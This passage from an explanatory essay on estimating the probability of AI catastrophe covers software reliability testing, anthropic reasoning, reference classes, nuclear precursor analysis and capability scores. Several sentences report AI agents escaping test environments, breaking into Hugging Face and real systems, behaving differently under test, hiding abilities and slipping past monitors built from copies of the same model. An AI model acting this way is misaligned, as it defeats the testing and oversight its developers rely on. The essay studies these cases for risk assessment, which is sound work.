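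If the hazard is falling instead, the clean record understates how safe the next few years are. The answer depends on how the hazard is changing, and a count of zero is hardly any evidence of that. The count also leaves out near misses, which may be better evidence. Some recent trials are unfinished, because a model released last month could still contribute to a disaster next year.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a development method that has produced a safe product every time. If nothing was known beforehand about the method's success rate, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next product is safe after *n* successes. A company whose first ten models were all safe would have a 92% chance that the eleventh is safe and an 8% chance that it is not. Littlewood and Strigini think even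 this is probably optimistic, because it requires the new product to be similar to the old ones. Nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

A product's reliability depends on how it is used as well as how it is designed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that engineers can't use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another. When a company takes a model that has only answered questions and gives it access to bank accounts or a power grid, the model's earlier record may no longer apply, even though the model is the same.

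### How much testing can add

A developer could try to make up for the short history by testing each new model thoroughly before release. Aviation engineers have studied this idea closely, because the software that controls an aircraft is often required to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

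*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long such tests would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years on average, and such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies. A reliable estimate would also require more than one failure. These calculations assume a constant probability of failure. Butler and Finelli add that if the probability changes over time, engineers need even more testing.

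Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first and the rare ones take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, so engineers have to build up a fresh record after each repair. The same presumably applies when an AI company retrains a model to remove a dangerous behaviour.

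Littlewood and Strigini also show that an observer who starts with no view about a system, and then sees it run for some time without failing, should give even odds that it will run for the same length of time again. To be even moderately confident that it will run for a billion hours without failing, that observer must first watch it do so for a billion hours. Someone with a strong prior can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. In one of their examples, engineers want at least even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing. A 1,000-hour test without a failure raises their estimate to 50% only if it was already 46%.

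Computers have become much faster since then, and AI developers can run millions of test conversations without waiting for the public to have them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after 20 years and agreed that simulation had made far more testing possible. They also complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000, when they had argued that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. The rule of three gives a rough idea of the limit for AI. If people have a billion conversations with a model each year (an invented number), the developer needs about 300 billion test conversations without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of one is below 1%.

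Even if a company could afford this much testing, it would have to trust the test. As testing becomes cheaper, Littlewood and Strigini write, the main doubt moves from the number of tests to whether testers can trust the equipment and their method for telling a correct result from a wrong one. This is a serious worry for AI, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, or break out of the test environment as OpenAI's agents did. A test also can't include a real catastrophe, so developers have to look for behaviour that would lead to one, and they may not recognise it.

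### If nobody were left to count

People can only ever find zero human extinctions in their past, however dangerous the world is. Surgeons can count the patients who died, but if AI had killed everyone in 2024, nobody would be around in 2026 to record it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this leads us to underestimate the risk of events that could have wiped us out. They illustrate it with a supervolcano. Let *P* be the probability that a huge eruption occurs during some period, and *Q* the probability that humanity survives it. For people who exist afterwards, the probability that an eruption lies in their past is

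PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

If an eruption has a 50% probability (*P*) and people have a 10% chance of surviving it (*Q*), then out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have the eruption and people would survive on 50 of those. With the 500 planets that had no eruption, that makes 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Anyone who took 9% for the true probability would be too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should place no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

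The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that, given our survival, the true rate of such events is probably higher than the rate in the historical record. But our survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, since dangerous worlds are less likely to have survivors. He argues that these two effects cancel out, so the historical rate is a reasonable guide. He admits he finds the exact position of Ćirković and colleagues hard to pin down.

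As an example with invented numbers, suppose Earth is equally likely to be a dangerous planet, with a 50% chance of an eruption, or a quiet one, with a 10% chance. Out of 1,000 planets of each kind, 500 dangerous ones and 900 quiet ones have no eruption, and all of these are inhabited. If we find no eruption in our past, the chance that our planet is dangerous is 500 in 1,400, or 36%. Ignoring observer selection and simply comparing the 50% and 90% chances of no eruption gives the same answer. If *Q* is again 10%, 550 of the dangerous planets and 910 of the quiet ones are inhabited, so learning that our planet is inhabited should already lower the odds that it is dangerous. A defender of the shadow argument can get a higher answer, 48%, by keeping the odds even after learning this.

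Survival seems to be evidence about the level of risk, even though nobody could have observed anything else. Someone who survives ten trigger pulls in Russian roulette could not have observed dying, but would still be right to suspect that the gun was empty. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a forum post, applies the same reasoning to the Cold War. It starts with even odds between a high nuclear risk, under which humanity had a 1% chance of avoiding extinction, and a low one, under which it had a 90% chance. Given that humanity survived, the probability of the high risk falls to 1.1%.

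Whoever is right, the shadow could affect only estimates for events that might leave no observers. An AI disaster that killed 1,000 people, or even a million, would leave more than eight billion others to record it, so *Q* would be 1 and the correction would disappear. Even if a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, *Q* would be close to 1. Ćirković and colleagues also wrote mainly about natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, for which scientists have millions of years of geological evidence.

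With only four years of evidence, the dispute makes almost no difference to the estimated risk of extinction by AI. The forecaster who started at 1% a year should lower her estimate to 0.96% if Thomas is right that our survival counts as evidence, and keep it at 1% if he is wrong.

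## Choosing reference classes and base rates

Most forecasters justify a starting probability, or prior (such as 1% or 10% a year), by choosing a reference class, which is a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. They then work out the class's base rate, which is how often the event occurred within it. *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, notes that people often use "base rate" interchangeably with "reference class" and "prior". The difference matters because two people can agree on a class's base rate but hold different priors if one of them thinks the class is a poor match.

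The procedure is to list candidate classes, count the cases and events in each, adjust for known differences, weight the classes, and report the spread as well as the average. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), teaching notes by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, applies the first steps to estimating, as of November 2021, the chance that Joe Biden would be president on 1 November 2024. American presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. But Biden had already served 288 days, and leaving out the five terms that ended sooner gives 49 of 53, or 92%. Men of Biden's age are another class, with death rates in actuarial tables. A forecaster who puts a quarter of the weight on 84% and the rest on 92% gets 90%, and should also report that the two rates differ by eight percentage points.

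Biden was still president on that date. Either count would have led us to expect this, so the outcome doesn't settle which class was better. This is the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no rule for choosing among them. For questions about AI, the choice is much wider. *Multitudinous outside views*, a forum post by a superforecaster, considers several starting points for one such question, including DeepMind's founding in 2010 and IBM Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. The superforecaster expects a dozen AI researchers to suggest at least another dozen classes, and recommends consulting many of them.

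### Events that killed at least 1% of humanity

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He kept the events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, then picked out those that killed at least 1% in less than a decade.

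| Type of event | Killed at least 0.1% | Killed at least 1% in under a decade |
|---|---|---|
| War | 33 | 5 |
| Famine | 28 | 8 |
| Epidemic | 15 | 4 |
| Forced labour | 6 | 0 |
| Natural disaster | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 85 | 17 |
| Of these, since 1500 | 51 | 11 |

Eleven events since 1500 have killed at least 1% of humanity, a rate of about 2% a year. Above that threshold, frequency fell roughly in proportion to the share of humanity killed, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. Steinhardt uses this relationship to estimate that events killing 10% of humanity occur at a rate of 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years. The estimate depends more on the power law than on counted events, since a rate of 0.2% implies only about one such event since 1500. It is still a useful check on the 2022 forecasting tournament, which asked about almost the same event. From 2022 to 2100, 0.2% a year adds up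 to 14%, between the superforecasters' 9% and the experts' 20%.

The counts are rough. The lists show more catastrophes in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even famines increased, though better farming should have reduced them, so Steinhardt suspects that historians recorded more of the catastrophes that happened. The Taiping Rebellion appears twice, as a war and as a famine. The rate may also have changed recently. Steinhardt finds nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second. Starting the count in 1950 therefore gives a much lower base rate than starting it in 1500.

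By Steinhardt's count, none of the many technologies people have introduced has caused a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, so being a new technology can't by itself put AI far above the base rate. He attributes the catastrophes that did occur to large natural events, self-replicating organisms that their victims had not adapted to, and coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power. AI shares some traits with the last two causes. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, developers can train AI systems to coordinate, and Steinhardt thinks they may seek power. He therefore adds 10 percentage points for AI to the historical base rate of 5% over 25 years. Those 10 points are about 0.4% a year, twice the historical rate from all causes.

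Both stages of Steinhardt's estimate have weaknesses. The first stage's claim that no technology has caused a catastrophe depends partly on his categories, which put deaths in the Second World War under war even though industrial weapons did much of the killing. The second stage finds that self-replicators or coordinated groups caused many past catastrophes, but estimating the danger from AI requires knowing how often a new self-replicator or coordinated group causes one. Calculating that rate would mean counting the harmless cases too, and his lists leave them out, although he explains that most predators and pathogens don't wipe out their victims. The extra 10 points are therefore his historically informed judgement rather than a calculation.

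His other reference class is species extinction. The fossil record suggests about one extinction per species per million years, which would remove 4% of species in 40,000 years. Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, around 34% of mammals died out. According to the review he follows, humans were the main cause and climate change contributed. The losses were lightest in Africa, where other mammals had evolved alongside humans.

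### Five classes for extinction by AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff looks for reference classes that fit superhuman AI more directly. He estimates how likely such a system is to cause human extinction, and what share of humanity's resources it would control, in its first ten and first fifty years. Unlike Hubinger's forecast, these figures assume that superhuman AI exists. But his headline gives the extinction risk "by 2070", which matches the fifty-year figures only if the system arrives around 2020.

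This table gives his fifty-year estimates for extinction. Each class contains several estimates, so it has its own range and averages.

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0–67% | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance of extinction from asteroids, bioweapons, nuclear war and others | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
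| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction, given none so far | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| AI systems so far | Deaths in reported incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0–0.104% | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Product defects | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat, and deaths from defects | almost 0–58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |

The range for AI systems so far must contain a mistake, because the average is higher than the maximum. The maximum of 0.104% is the same as in his ten-year table, and the fifty-year value should probably be about 0.52%.

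In the species reference class, the base rate depends heavily on which species count as newly intelligent. Half of all megafauna species (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived, so the base rate is 50% if only humans count. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven great ape species, so averaging the same extinctions over all eight gives 6.25%. Averaging them over about 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

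Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast AI would act. A 34% loss spread evenly over 40,000 years is about 0.05% in fifty years. As an alternative, he considers measuring time in computations instead of years. A superhuman AI could do as much computing in fifty years as humanity did up to the extinctions, so on this measure he applies the whole 34% loss to those fifty years. He gives the two measures equal weight. Someone who thinks that building factories or killing people takes real time, however fast an AI computes, would put more weight on calendar years and get a much lower estimate.

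For the reference class of threatening inventions, he lists past technologies that people might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, so he uses the Jeffreys prior, and the resulting probability depends almost entirely on the length of the list. It is 5% with nine broad categories and 0.6% with about 80 separate inventions. He regards this class as giving something closer to an upper bound than an estimate. He puts little trust in the product defects class, and less in the record of AI systems so far, because that record has too few deaths to show how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger. None of the curves he fitted to those deaths passed a statistical test.

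Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to newly capable species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the other reference classes. His overall fifty-year average is 3.75% with one kind of mean and 0.03% with the other, and he says different ways of combining the classes give results from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The corresponding ten-year averages are 1% and 0.007%.

His results for takeover are much higher. Newly capable species have taken about 6% of the resources available to others, governments and companies hold about 20% of people's resources, and a major invention has about a 14% chance of transforming the world. Projections of automation give AI about 31% of the economy. His overall range is 5% to 60%, with means of 16% and 26%. The 26%, a geometric mean, is hard to reconcile with his four classes, because weighting them equally would give about 5%, or less if newly capable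 species had the most weight, as he says they do.

Even if the 16% is right, it is mostly an expected share of resources under AI control, not the chance that people lose control. A company that lets AI run its warehouses adds to that share even when its managers can switch the system off. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that AI control in this sense could benefit people.

### Changing the weights and the average

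The two kinds of mean combine the classes differently. If class 1 has weight w₁ and probability p₁, and so on, with weights that add up to 1, then

arithmetic mean = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

geometric mean = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ

Freitas-Groff applies the geometric mean to odds instead of probabilities, but for numbers this small the results are nearly the same. He describes his weights only in words in the report itself. Weights of 53% on newly capable species, 38% on known extinction threats and 3% on each of the other three classes come very close to both of his averages. The arithmetic calculation is

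0.53 × 6.69% + 0.38 × 0.0054% + 0.03 × (3.94% + 0.072% + 2.29%) = 3.7%

Newly capable species contribute 3.5 of those 3.7 percentage points. Known extinction threats have more than a third of the weight but add almost nothing to the sum because their probability is tiny. In a geometric mean, the same tiny probability lowers the whole product.

The next table repeats the calculation with other weights. The first column of results uses the arithmetic mean of each class, and the second uses the geometric mean.

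| Weights | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| 53% species, 38% known threats, 3% each for the rest | 3.7% | 0.03% |
| 38% species, 53% known threats, 3% each for the rest | 2.7% | 0.01% |
| 20% each | 2.6% | 0.09% |
| 90% species, 2.5% each for the rest | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| 90% known threats, 2.5% each for the rest | 0.3% | 0.0007% |

Swapping the weights of the two main classes lowers the arithmetic mean by about a quarter, while switching to the geometric mean with the weights unchanged lowers the estimate more than a hundredfold. The highest figure in the table is more than 8,000 times the lowest, though every figure comes from the same historical data.

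Whether to take the arithmetic or the geometric mean of estimates from different reference classes depends on what the estimates represent. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the true risk is 10% and an even chance that it is 0.001%. Her probability of catastrophe is then the arithmetic mean, about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the risk is 10%. The geometric mean, 0.1%, would ignore most of that danger. But if she treats the estimates as rough measurements of a single quantity, each too high or too low by some unknown factor, the geometric mean is more sensible, because one wild overestimate distorts it less.

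When reference classes imply different processes, as species extinctions and asteroid strikes do, the first description seems closer to the truth and favours the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the class with the highest estimate, so the weight on that class needs the most careful defence. The geometric mean becomes zero if any estimate is zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest value, and the result then depends on that replacement.

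Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude. He prefers to show the whole distribution, and concludes that the risk of an AGI catastrophe is more likely than not below 3%. Showing the distribution is a good idea, but this conclusion could reassure people too much. In a hypothetical case with a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 30%, the risk is probably below 3%, but the overall probability of a catastrophe is 12.6%.

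### Whether any of these classes applies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reject using base rates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a base rate is reliable only to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the event being forecast. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones. For car accidents, they suggest that estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who noted that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency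 conversion.

They argue that extinction by AI lies much further along this scale, although they concede that the difference is one of degree. They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and conclude that none of them provides evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. Asteroids are different because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Beard and colleagues likewise call attempts to quantify extinction risk speculative, partly because the risk tends to arise from complex systems that are hard to model.

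The objection applies only in part to Freitas-Groff, who assumes that superhuman AI exists and so doesn't need a reference class for its development. It does seem right about loss of control, since mammoths did not build humans, test them or have a way to switch them off. Freitas-Groff allows that his figures from the species class might be too high because people get to design AI, but he can't use any case in that class to estimate by how much.

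One reply is that someone who refuses to choose a reference class still needs a prior. A reader made a version of this point in a comment on the essay, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction costs $100 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. A government that rejects the restriction because its costs exceed its benefits is acting as if the probability of the catastrophe were below 0.1%.

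Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that their argument is about legitimacy, not cost. They think a government may not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimate of the risk. This position is coherent and doesn't require an unstated estimate, but it only settles who has to make the case. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety still needs some estimate of the risk, and this position doesn't help it choose one.

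Another reply is that several reference classes together limit the plausible answers, even if each is poor. Critics call the exchange of rival classes "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff admits that there are many classes to choose from, but points out that only one, the megafauna that humans wiped out, implies a probability of extinction well above 50%. Anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than not therefore has to rely on that case or explain why AI is worse than everything in the other classes, while someone who says one in a billion has to explain why AI is so much safer than known threats such as bioweapons.

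An estimate outside the range of all the reference classes needs an explanation, but it can still be right, because errors in different classes needn't cancel out. Asteroids, car defects and most past inventions don't pursue goals, so if goal-seeking is what makes AI dangerous, their base rates are all too low for AI. The analyst also chooses the classes, and could lower the average by adding another harmless technology.

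Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives the fullest reply. It uses base rates to clarify what is new about the present, so that the argument can concentrate on it. Converting probabilities to odds shows how much the new features would have to raise the risk. Going from the 0.0054% for known extinction threats to a 10% risk multiplies the odds by about 2,000, so anyone who argues for 10% from that base rate has to show that agency, self-copying and the other special features of AI raise the odds of extinction that much. Starting from the 6.69% for newly capable species, the required factor is only about 1.5, but the argument then depends on the comparison between AI and early humans.

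One of those features has some historical support. Humans apparently wiped out 62–80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, and 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. This suggests that an abrupt jump in AI ability would be more dangerous than a gradual one, though it doesn't show how likely an abrupt jump is. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept this use of history, since they agree that past events can offer qualitative insights. But they deny that the resulting number is reliable enough for policy, and given the 8,000-fold range above, it is hard to disagree when the number is a risk of extinction.

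### Harms with better reference classes

The case against base rates is much weaker for less extreme harms. Steinhardt's list contains 15 epidemics that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, so a forecaster can use past cases to estimate the chance of another. Wars have even longer records. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits 111 types of statistical distribution to data on war deaths from 1400 to 2000. Some distributions can be ruled out because they fit the recorded wars badly. Those that remain can give very different probabilities of extinction, and there is no data on wars that deadly to help choose between them.

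The same is true of AI incidents. Freitas-Groff's extrapolation from a handful of deaths to eight billion was unreliable, but the database he used can help answer narrower questions. He found that about 11% of major AI companies had a reported "critical" incident, meaning one that killed many people or seriously disrupted national or global interests, or came close to either. This is a base rate for events that have happened, although the definition is broad and the number of companies is small.

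Cyberattacks and biological attacks also happened before AI could help with them, which gives analysts a starting rate to adjust. They then need to estimate the uplift from AI, a narrower task than estimating the probability of the whole event. Freitas-Groff cites a study that found about one bioterrorist attack a year. If AI raised the number of attacks by 50%, a figure invented for illustration, the rate would be 1.5 a year, and analysts could expect five extra attacks within a decade. The rate for attacks that kill more than 1,000 people would be less certain, because such attacks are much rarer and AI might change how deadly attacks are as well as how often they occur.

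## Using incidents and measured capabilities as indicators

Analysts can't measure the risk of an AI catastrophe, so they infer it from indicators, which are things they can measure now. Two kinds of indicator are near misses and scores on tests of what AI systems can do. Near misses happen far more often than catastrophes, so they provide evidence that a record of zero catastrophes can't. To turn either indicator into a probability of catastrophe, an analyst has to estimate what would follow from the near miss or the capability.

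### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that completed part of the path to a catastrophe, in this case damage to a reactor's core, without causing one. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts work out how close each event came to core damage.

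Analysts start with the reports that plant operators have to file, recently about 100 to 200 a year. They discard around 85% of these at a first screening. For an event that needs a full analysis, they use a computer model of that plant, which includes the probability that each important pump, valve or generator fails when needed. They change the model to match what happened, so if a generator failed, its failure probability becomes 1. The model then calculates the probability that the remaining barriers would have failed too.

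If the event shut down the reactor or otherwise started a possible accident, the result is the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was only out of order, the result is how much the defect raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if at least one in a thousand.

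In 2002, the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that a leak had corroded a cavity in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. Only the stainless-steel lining held in the pressure over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The plant had two other defects. Debris could have clogged the sump that supplies the emergency cooling systems with water after a leak, and the high-pressure pumps would probably have failed if that water contained debris. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimates that the three defects together raised the probability of core damage over one year by 0.006, or about 1 in 170.

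Most of this comes from one sequence of failures. The analysts put the chance of a large break at 0.03 for the year, compared with five in a million normally. They gave the sump a 0.2 chance of clogging after such a break and the operators a 0.8 chance of failing to recover from it:

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.005

The defects were much more dangerous together than apart. Calculated separately, the risk was about 0.0006 for the corroded lid, 0.000003 for the pumps and 0.000001 for the debris. These add up to a tenth of the combined figure, so anyone who had logged the defects as three unrelated incidents would have missed most of the risk.

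Even with a detailed model of the plant, the estimate of 0.006 is uncertain. The analysts had to rely partly on experts' judgements of how large the cavity had been a year earlier, and changing the assumptions about breaks and the sump gave results ranging from about 0.002 to 0.03.

The NRC's list of significant precursors allows a rough check of the method. If the probabilities are about right, their sum should be close to the number of accidents that occurred. The probabilities for precursors from 1973 until the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 add up to about 0.9, and there was one accident. The probabilities from then until Davis-Besse, the most recent precursor on the list, add up to about 0.11, and there was no accident. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with one accident more or fewer the sums and counts would no longer match, and the analysts calculated all of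 these figures after Three Mile Island. Most of the first sum also comes from just two events, a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 (0.4) and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978 (0.3).

### Ten AI incidents at one in a thousand

The AI incidents of 2026 look like precursors to a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's Claude models got into real computer systems during tests, but neither episode is known to have killed anyone.

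Suppose there are *N* such incidents a year, and each has the same probability *q* of becoming a catastrophe. If they are independent, the yearly probability of at least one catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

which is close to N × q when that product is small. With ten serious incidents a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance for each (both numbers are invented), the risk is about 1% a year. The next table varies both numbers.

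| Chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe | 5 incidents a year | 10 incidents a year | 20 incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Miscounting the incidents by a factor of two changes the estimated risk by about the same factor. But *q* could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so it accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. At Davis-Besse, the plausible range was about fifteenfold even though the analysts knew how every pump was connected.

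To cause a catastrophe, the agents in the Hugging Face attack would still have had to reach a system that people's lives depend on, do serious damage there, and avoid being stopped in time. An analyst would estimate *q* by multiplying the chances of these three steps. If each chance is one in ten, again an invented number, *q* is 1 in 1,000. Doubling all three chances makes it 1 in 125, and halving them makes it 1 in 8,000. With ten incidents a year, the yearly risk would be 7.7% in the first case and 0.12% in the second.

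Multiplying the chances also assumes that the barriers fail independently. Davis-Besse had two separate emergency cooling trains, but both drew water from the same sump, so a clog would have disabled both. An AI company might have the same problem if it used two copies of one model to watch for bad behaviour, since a trick that got past one copy would probably get past the other.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why it is hard to build the equivalent of a plant model for AI. Engineers can break a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but they can't easily divide a neural network into parts like these. Unlike a pump, an AI system may also discover and exploit a weakness that its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating likelihood in broad bands, such as orders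 of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. For the ten incidents, an analyst might therefore put *q* between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the yearly risk between 0.1% and 10%. That range may be too wide to help a government much, but a single figure of 1% would hide how little anyone knows about *q*.

### Why incident counts mislead

A count gives every incident the same weight, regardless of how serious it is. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 74 precursors at American nuclear plants from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, less than 3% of the count, account for about 65% of the total risk. A count of AI incidents has the same weakness if a chatbot's bad medical advice and an escape from a test environment each count as one incident.

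Incident counts can also change because reporting changes. Suppose 20 serious incidents happen every year, but companies disclose five one year and ten the next, after a new law requires disclosure. The count doubles although the danger is the same. A company that looks harder for bad behaviour will find more of it, so punishing companies for high counts discourages them from looking. Nuclear plants have long had to report events under federal rules, which makes their counts easier to compare over time. Even so, one of the ten precursors in 2024 came from an inspection finding and had no operator's report.

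Incident counts also depend on exposure, which is the amount of use during which something could go wrong. Suppose AI agents cause 10 incidents in a million hours of work one year and 20 in four million hours the next. The rate per hour has halved, so a developer can truthfully claim that its agents have become safer. But the number of incidents has doubled, and if each is as dangerous as before, so has the yearly risk to everyone else. A report on AI incidents should therefore include both the rate and the total.

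Minor and major accidents may also have different causes. A developer could halve the number of times its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice without affecting whether its agents escape human control. A falling count of minor accidents is good evidence about major ones only if the same faults lead to both, which an analyst has to show for each type of incident. This is another reason to trace every event forward along the path to core damage, as the NRC does. The NRC has even used the results as a target, aiming for no more than one significant precursor a year.

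### Whether a near miss is good news

People can interpret the same near miss as evidence of danger or of safety, and both interpretations can be partly right. An escape from a test environment shows that escapes happen, but if a later safeguard stopped it, the incident is also some evidence that the safeguard works.

A stopped escape attempt is only weak evidence that a safeguard is reliable. Suppose an analyst thinks a safeguard is equally likely to stop 90% or 99% of escape attempts. After it stops one attempt, she should still put 48% on the lower rate. After it stops ten out of ten, she should put 28% on it. But if she had expected two attempts a year and there were ten, she has good reason to raise her estimate of their frequency. In this example, the ten near misses should probably worry her more than they reassure her.

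A near miss is reassuring only if a safeguard prevented the worse outcome. At Davis-Besse, the lining kept the reactor vessel from bursting at the cavity, but NRC inspectors pointed out that the structural design hadn't relied on the lining to hold pressure. The plant was lucky, so the outcome was little evidence of how well its safety systems worked. Similarly, if an AI agent breaks into a company's network and does little damage because it didn't try to do more, the limited damage isn't evidence that the company's defences work.

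Experiments suggest that people tend to make this mistake. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked participants to evaluate the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and better than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to keep driving when a storm might damage it. Those who had learned of earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk than those who hadn't.

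The way a near miss is described can reverse this effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin tested scenarios that included hurricanes and deepwater oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. These experiments didn't involve AI, but they give a reason to be careful with company reports that describe an incident only as contained. It would help if such reports also listed what stopped the incident and whether that barrier was designed to do so.

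### What a capability score leaves out

Incidents show what AI systems have already done, while capability tests can give warning before anything goes wrong. One popular measure is the time horizon developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Another measure is a model's result on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers see how much of an attack the model can carry out.

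Capability scores measure ability under test conditions. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stop at such measurements. They argue that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate, because it doesn't give a likelihood or an amount of harm. It also tends to leave out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how an attack would lead to harm.

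To estimate harm from a model's capabilities, an analyst has to consider at least four other factors: intent (a person or the model itself has to attempt something harmful), access to the model, the strength of its safeguards, and exposure (how many people or systems an attack could reach). If one company sells a model to the public and another gives an equally capable model to a hundred vetted testers, the two models will have the same capability score but probably pose very different risks.

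Safeguards also affect how much a given level of ability matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at a certain attack only 5% of the time, which would be a poor score on a cyber range. An attacker who can try 20 times, with the same independent chance each time, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that somebody notices and stops the attacker for good, the chance of success with the same model falls to 33%. A time horizon set at 50% success doesn't show whether failed attempts are likely to be caught, and doubling the time horizon needn't double the risk.

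Low scores on capability tests are more informative than high ones. If a model can't complete an essential step of an attack, even with good tools and many attempts, it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by that route. This assumes that the testers tried hard enough and that the model didn't hide its ability. A high score only removes one reason for thinking the risk is low. That may be enough for a company to decide when to add safeguards, but it isn't enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

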